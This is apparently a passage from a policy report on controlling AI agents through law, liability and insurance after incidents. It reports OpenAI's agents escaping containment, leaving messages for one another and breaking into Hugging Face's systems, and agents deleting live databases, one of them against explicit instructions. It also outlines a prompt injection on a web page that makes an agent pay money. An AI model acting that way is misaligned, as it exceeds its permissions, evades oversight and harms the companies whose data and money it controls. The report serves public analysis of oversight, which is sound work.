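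Google's response is harder to judge. Comparing it fairly with OpenAI's would require dated changes to Google's training and testing environments, like those OpenAI published, and some evidence of why Google made them. A public promise to take safety seriously would not be enough, because OpenAI had monitors and a written framework before July, and they still did not cover the tests.

METR's experience with Anthropic is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's reforms. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in July, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check the technical findings. Most companies accept less outside scrutiny than this after an accident. But the investigation covered the intrusion, and the evidence that the later controls work still comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests and from the September escape, which the monitors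 detected quickly but which was slow to be stopped.

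## Law, liability and insurance for AI agents

OpenAI adopted its new controls voluntarily and can relax them. A mandate, a liability shift or an insurer's condition could also affect companies that have had no public accident, including those that connect an agent to their own databases and payment systems. The laws passed so far mostly require monitoring and reporting. A few give someone the power to stop a system, and hardly any require a control that blocks a particular action.

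### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on stopping an AI system. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The system must then halt in a safe state.

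A stop button can only prevent harm that develops slowly enough for people to react. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to press a button. OpenAI's agents took three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems, so a button would have stopped them if somebody had decided to press it.

One paragraph of Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. It requires that "no action or decision is taken" on the result until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a preventive control, and the second person makes careless approval less likely. But the two-person requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, and a false match in those areas could do some of the most harm.

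These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed the start for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. For AI in regulated products, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same months for the new dates. Orrick attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, which resembles what happened with the American railroads' braking deadline. A high-risk system that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt unless its maker later modifies it substantially, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

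Even then, most coding agents will fall outside Article 14, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. People disagree about what effective oversight means for the agents it does cover. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a Commission-hosted forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that a person or system must permit, refer or deny every consequential action. An agent that may read, export and delete data could pass a test of each ability and still do serious damage by using all three in sequence. Sirkkavaara develops a tool that makes such decisions, and so has an interest in this reading.

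Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more important question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions, and that banks do not review every keystroke of every employee. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and send a small share to a person for review. The wording of Article 14 does not settle the argument. The PocketOS case suggests that narrow permissions should come first, since a token that could not delete anything would have stopped the agent without anyone having to judge its actions. Checking each action is still useful when the agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job.

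### State laws on the largest developers

American states have concentrated on the companies that train the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes the enacted version as weakened. California's SB 53 also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

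These controls are detective because a regulator who receives a report can press the developer to change something only after the incident has happened. Published plans can help prevent incidents if a developer promises to stop at some threshold and is legally bound by that promise, but the developer still chooses the threshold.

The laws also focus on developers, while many of the losses happen at companies that use agents. A car rental software firm that gives an agent a token with too many permissions has no duties under a law about training frontier models.

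### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the government stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with other sponsors on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill runs to more than 60 pages, so its sponsors had almost certainly written most of it before the disclosure. But the intrusion did affect later work on the bill, and in August another sponsor, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A bill also already existed when the Chatsworth train crash happened.

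The duties in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit.
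- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

Separately, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order "suspending or restricting" the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Covering internal use is important because OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove most of the July intrusion. An order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

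The bill allows such an order only for a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deleting a booking database falls far below that threshold. Even ten thousand separate deletions at $50,000 each, or $500 million in total, would not qualify. The escape of OpenAI's agents might have counted as "loss of control", but that leads only to a report, not an order to stop.

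The process is also slow compared with how fast an agent can act. A verifier who determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a verifier had determined this when OpenAI's agents got online on 8 July and had taken the full 72 hours, the referral would have arrived on 11 July, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The order is better suited to keeping a dangerous model switched off than to stopping it quickly. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

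### Who checks the developers

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) uses METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion to show what outside verifiers need. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the agreed scope did not cover how well OpenAI had investigated the accident or planned its repairs. METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations had influenced some of its drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to see unredacted material at any time, which would make them less dependent on developers' goodwill.

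The developer would still hire the verifier, an arrangement that failed badly when steamboat owners paid their own inspectors after 1838. The bill addresses this risk with rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing a licence. But it would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could therefore lose its business but would not share the loss from a catastrophe, whereas Hartford Steam Boiler had to pay when a boiler that its inspectors had passed exploded.

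Singh also wants a preventive control inside the company. After a failure, a safety team would have the authority to refuse a restart until there was enough evidence that the safeguards could contain the agents. Before OpenAI resumed testing in July, such a team could have insisted on asking why agents were leaving messages for one another.

### After the November 2026 elections

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by the end of November 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another July bill would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) cited a lack of consensus and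 President Trump's opposition to regulation as the obstacles to legislation.

The FRONTIER Act stalled in September, when the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said it would no longer advance. Trahan and Obernolte have since released a revised outline, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, drawing on a New York Times report. The outline would require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue and allow corrective orders when serious risks go unaddressed. Faisal mentions no requirement to contain models.

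Democrats won both chambers in November and will replace the committee chairs who blocked the bills when they take over in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and Trump could still veto them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

The patchwork of state laws is one reason developers might want a federal law. Singh notes that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside verification. The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed a bill like this without a containment rule, it would replace several sets of mostly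 detective controls with a single set and an emergency stop that officials might rarely use.

### Bank supervisors

Bank supervisors can act without waiting for Congress. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are asking banks how they use advanced AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on unnamed sources.

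A supervisor's questions put less pressure on a firm to add preventive controls than a mandate does. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup's trading controls for years, but the bank added the missing limit in London only after the 2022 trading error. Better recovery plans are useful, but they are corrective. Under the decision rule for blocking, they make continued monitoring more reasonable because they increase the share of a loss that can be recovered.

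| Instrument | Does it require a block? | Can somebody stop the system? | Does it require monitoring or reporting? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, most high-risk systems | No | Yes, the person overseeing it | Yes | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, remote identification of people | Yes, until two people confirm, with exceptions | Yes | Yes | Applies from December 2027 |
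| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | Passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Yes, with yearly audits | Passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | Yes, the Secretary of Commerce | Yes | Stalled |
| US bank regulators' questions | No | They ask whether the bank can | Yes, in practice | Under way |

### Who pays when an agent deletes data

None of these laws makes the party best able to prevent a database deletion pay for the loss. The FRONTIER Act's penalties, up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, would punish developers but not compensate customers. A customer would have to rely on its contract or ordinary negligence law.

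Software contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes, often to the fees the customer has paid. Suppose an agent deletes data worth $50,000, the customer pays the agent's supplier $2,400 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. Three companies could have prevented the loss, at invented costs:

| Who could prevent it, and how | Cost for each loss prevented | Share of the loss it bears | Is prevention worth it? |
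|---|---|---|---|
| The customer reads every approval prompt carefully | $60,000 | $47,600 | No |
| The agent's supplier runs an automated reviewer | $10,000 | $2,400 | No |
| The database host delays every deletion by 48 hours | $500 | $0 | No |

Nobody prevents the loss, although the host could do so by adding a delay, at 1% of what the data is worth. The host would add the delay if the law made it bear the whole loss. If the agent's supplier bore the loss instead, it would run the reviewer, which costs 20 times as much as the delay. The law therefore has to place liability on the company that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost, and with agents it is often unclear which company that is.

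The customer could also solve the problem by choosing a host that delays deletions, but only if it knows about the risk. PocketOS did not know that its token could delete live data. Railway added the delay after the accident even though no rule made it liable, presumably because its reputation was at stake. Reputation is an unreliable substitute for liability because it works only when an accident becomes widely known.

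Britain's refunds for transfer scams worked under easier conditions than those AI agents present. Every scam payment has a sending firm and a receiving firm, the loss is the amount of the payment, and a regulator can count the claims. When an agent deletes a database, the model, the coding tool, the access token, the host and the user's own instructions may all have contributed. The loss is also hard to value, and the host may recover the data a few days later.

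User carelessness is also a bigger problem with agents. Many Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and a supplier that had to refund every deletion would probably forbid this. The liability shift would then have a preventive effect, but it would annoy many people who use the setting safely on disposable copies of their work. A narrower rule might work better. It could make a host liable for live data that its system destroys immediately on a program's command, while leaving users responsible for data they could have restored during a delay. The host would be easy to identify, and adding the delay would be inexpensive.

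### When an agent makes a payment

European payment law already restricts agents, although it was written to stop thieves. Strong customer authentication requires a second proof of identity tied to a particular amount and payee. If that proof is a code on the customer's phone, an agent that can't read the phone can't complete the payment alone. The customer has to approve it, but may do so without looking at the details.

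The exemptions weaken this check, because an agent that makes many small purchases could avoid it entirely. The payment company would then be liable for unauthorised payments, but a customer who tells an agent to shop has arguably authorised whatever it buys, even if it orders 400 chairs instead of 40.

The British refund scheme would not cover the chairs either, because no criminal deceived anyone. The case is harder when a fraudster hides instructions on a web page that make the agent send money. The customer never saw the instructions, the agent used valid credentials, and the bank received an ordinary order. A court or regulator would have to decide whether to treat the payment as unauthorised, a scam or the customer's own mistake. That decision will largely determine whether banks have a reason to hold agents' payments.

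### What insurance policies exclude

Companies that cannot recover a loss from a supplier may claim on their own insurance. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes how different policies treat the same accident differently. The article is an opinion piece by a company founder and describes the policies second-hand.

| Type of policy | Treatment of AI | What this could mean for a company whose own agent deletes data |
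|---|---|---|
| General liability | Since January 2026, standard US wording (form CG 40 47) has been available to remove injury, property damage and advertising claims that generative AI causes | Little chance of cover if the policy includes the form |
| Directors' liability and professional mistakes | Some large insurers have sought approval to exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI | No cover if the policy includes the exclusion |
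| Cyber | Leading insurers have added wording that covers security failures caused by AI, and fraud by deepfake | Doubtful, because many policies assume an intruder |

The third row would affect a company like PocketOS. Its agent used a valid token and there was no attacker, so a policy that covers unauthorised access might not pay out. Ed Ventham of the broker Assured Cyber says that most cyber policies already cover AI-related security incidents (Garlick, 2026, *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*). That does not contradict Salangsang, because an agent's mistake may not count as a security incident. As a broker, Ventham also has an interest in presenting the cover as useful.

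Policies may also limit how much they pay for AI claims. In Salangsang's example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive at most $500,000 for an AI claim. Premiums and claims would be better evidence of how insurers rate agents, but policy wording on AI is only in its second year and few claims have tested it.

An exclusion can encourage prevention, because a company that knows it must bear the whole loss from its agents has more reason to restrict them. But Salangsang warns that insurers add exclusions quietly at renewal, and a company that wrongly believes it has cover may take less care than one with no insurance.

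### Insuring supervised agents

Insurers may start to distinguish between supervised and autonomous agents, though the evidence here is a lawyer's forecast and a broker's advice rather than policy terms. Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, told Garlick that insurers are probably moving towards covering supervised AI, and that fully autonomous agents could cause difficulties unless they have very detailed instructions about what not to do. Ventham, the broker, advised companies to govern an agent "like a privileged employee", with logged permissions, approval workflows and mandatory human oversight.

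Although intuitive, the distinction could favor the weaker control. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. An insurer that demanded human approval might push a company to replace a good automated check with prompts that its staff click through. Detailed instructions to the agent are no substitute for a control, since Replit's agent deleted a database after being told repeatedly to change nothing.

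A better condition would be one that an inspector can test:

| Condition | Type of control | How an insurer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login cannot delete live data | Preventive, a hard block | Use the login to try to delete a test record in the live system |
| A person approves risky actions | Preventive, a soft stop | Insert a dangerous request and see whether anyone refuses it |
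| The host delays deletions and keeps separate backups | Corrective, by keeping the loss recoverable | Delete a test database and restore it |
| The company logs what the agent does | Detective | Ask for the complete record of one day |
| The company has an AI policy, a list of tools and a risk assessment | None by itself | Read the documents, which shows only that they exist |

Salangsang lists the documents in the last row among those that may influence an insurer's price. They are the cheapest to collect but the easiest to produce without changing any practices, a problem cyber insurers also had with multi-factor authentication.

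A test on the day of renewal also goes out of date quickly. Somebody can give an agent a new access token the next morning, and the supplier may replace the model several times before the policy ends. To keep the results current, an insurer would need continuous access to the company's settings, which many companies would dislike.

### When one supplier's mistake hits everyone

Boiler explosions rarely happened at many factories on the same day, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model, and one bad update could make all of their agents fail together. According to Salangsang, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

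Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The average cost is $100 million a year, however the losses are connected, but the worst years differ enormously:

| How the losses are connected | A typical year | A very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Every loss is independent | $80–120 million | Rarely above $140 million |
| A tenth of the risk comes from one shared supplier | About $90 million | $10 billion, once in 1,000 years |
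| All of the risk comes from one shared supplier | Nothing | $10 billion, once in 100 years |

A premium of $10,000 from each customer covers the average cost in every row. In the last two rows, the insurer would also need about $10 billion in reserve or reinsurance for the year when everything fails. Some insurers avoid this by excluding events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once, which leaves customers without cover for what may be their largest loss.

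Only some preventive controls reduce the risk of many customers suffering losses at once. If every customer relies on the same supplier's automated reviewer, a fault in the reviewer could affect them all together, like the CrowdStrike update. Narrow permissions, separate backups and a deletion delay at an unrelated host work whichever model is at fault. An insurer that required them would reduce both the average loss and the chance that thousands of customers claim at the same time.

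### Will insurers lead?

The optimists' best evidence is that insurers can act sooner than legislators. The EU's stop button will not be compulsory before December 2027, and the FRONTIER Act must be reintroduced in a new Congress. Most business insurance is renewed every year, and insurers had already changed their policy wording by January 2026. They can also influence companies that use agents, which the American laws on frontier developers do not cover. As precedents, Hartford's boiler standards came before the first state boiler rules, and the factory mutuals made sprinklers normal without a law. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can price a risk that a regulator must either permit or forbid. Their argument fits agents well, because the same agent is harmless on a test copy and dangerous on live bookings.

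Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, goes further and wants a single specialised insurer for the largest developers. Companies that sell AI insurance gain customers if people believe it makes AI safer, so their forecasts need support from people who don't sell it.

The sceptics can reply that nobody has the loss records that made Hartford and the mutuals useful. Salangsang writes that it took a decade of claims to settle what the first cyber policies meant. Records of agents' mistakes from 2025 may be of little use in predicting those of 2027 models, much as old claims data are of little use in predicting losses from new methods of theft. Insurers that fear correlated losses can also exclude AI, which is easier than inspecting customers, and they then have no reason to send engineers to reduce the risk. The standard US form of January 2026 excluded AI.

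The sceptics have the stronger case about frontier developers. A catastrophe caused by one could exceed what any insurer can pay, there are few developers to spread the risk across, and nobody has useful claims data. The optimists are more convincing about ordinary companies that let agents work on company data. Those losses are smaller and more frequent, so claims data should accumulate, and an inspector can check within minutes whether an agent's login can delete a live database. Insurers will probably influence those companies first, provided that insurers set conditions on permissions and backups instead of accepting a signed AI policy.
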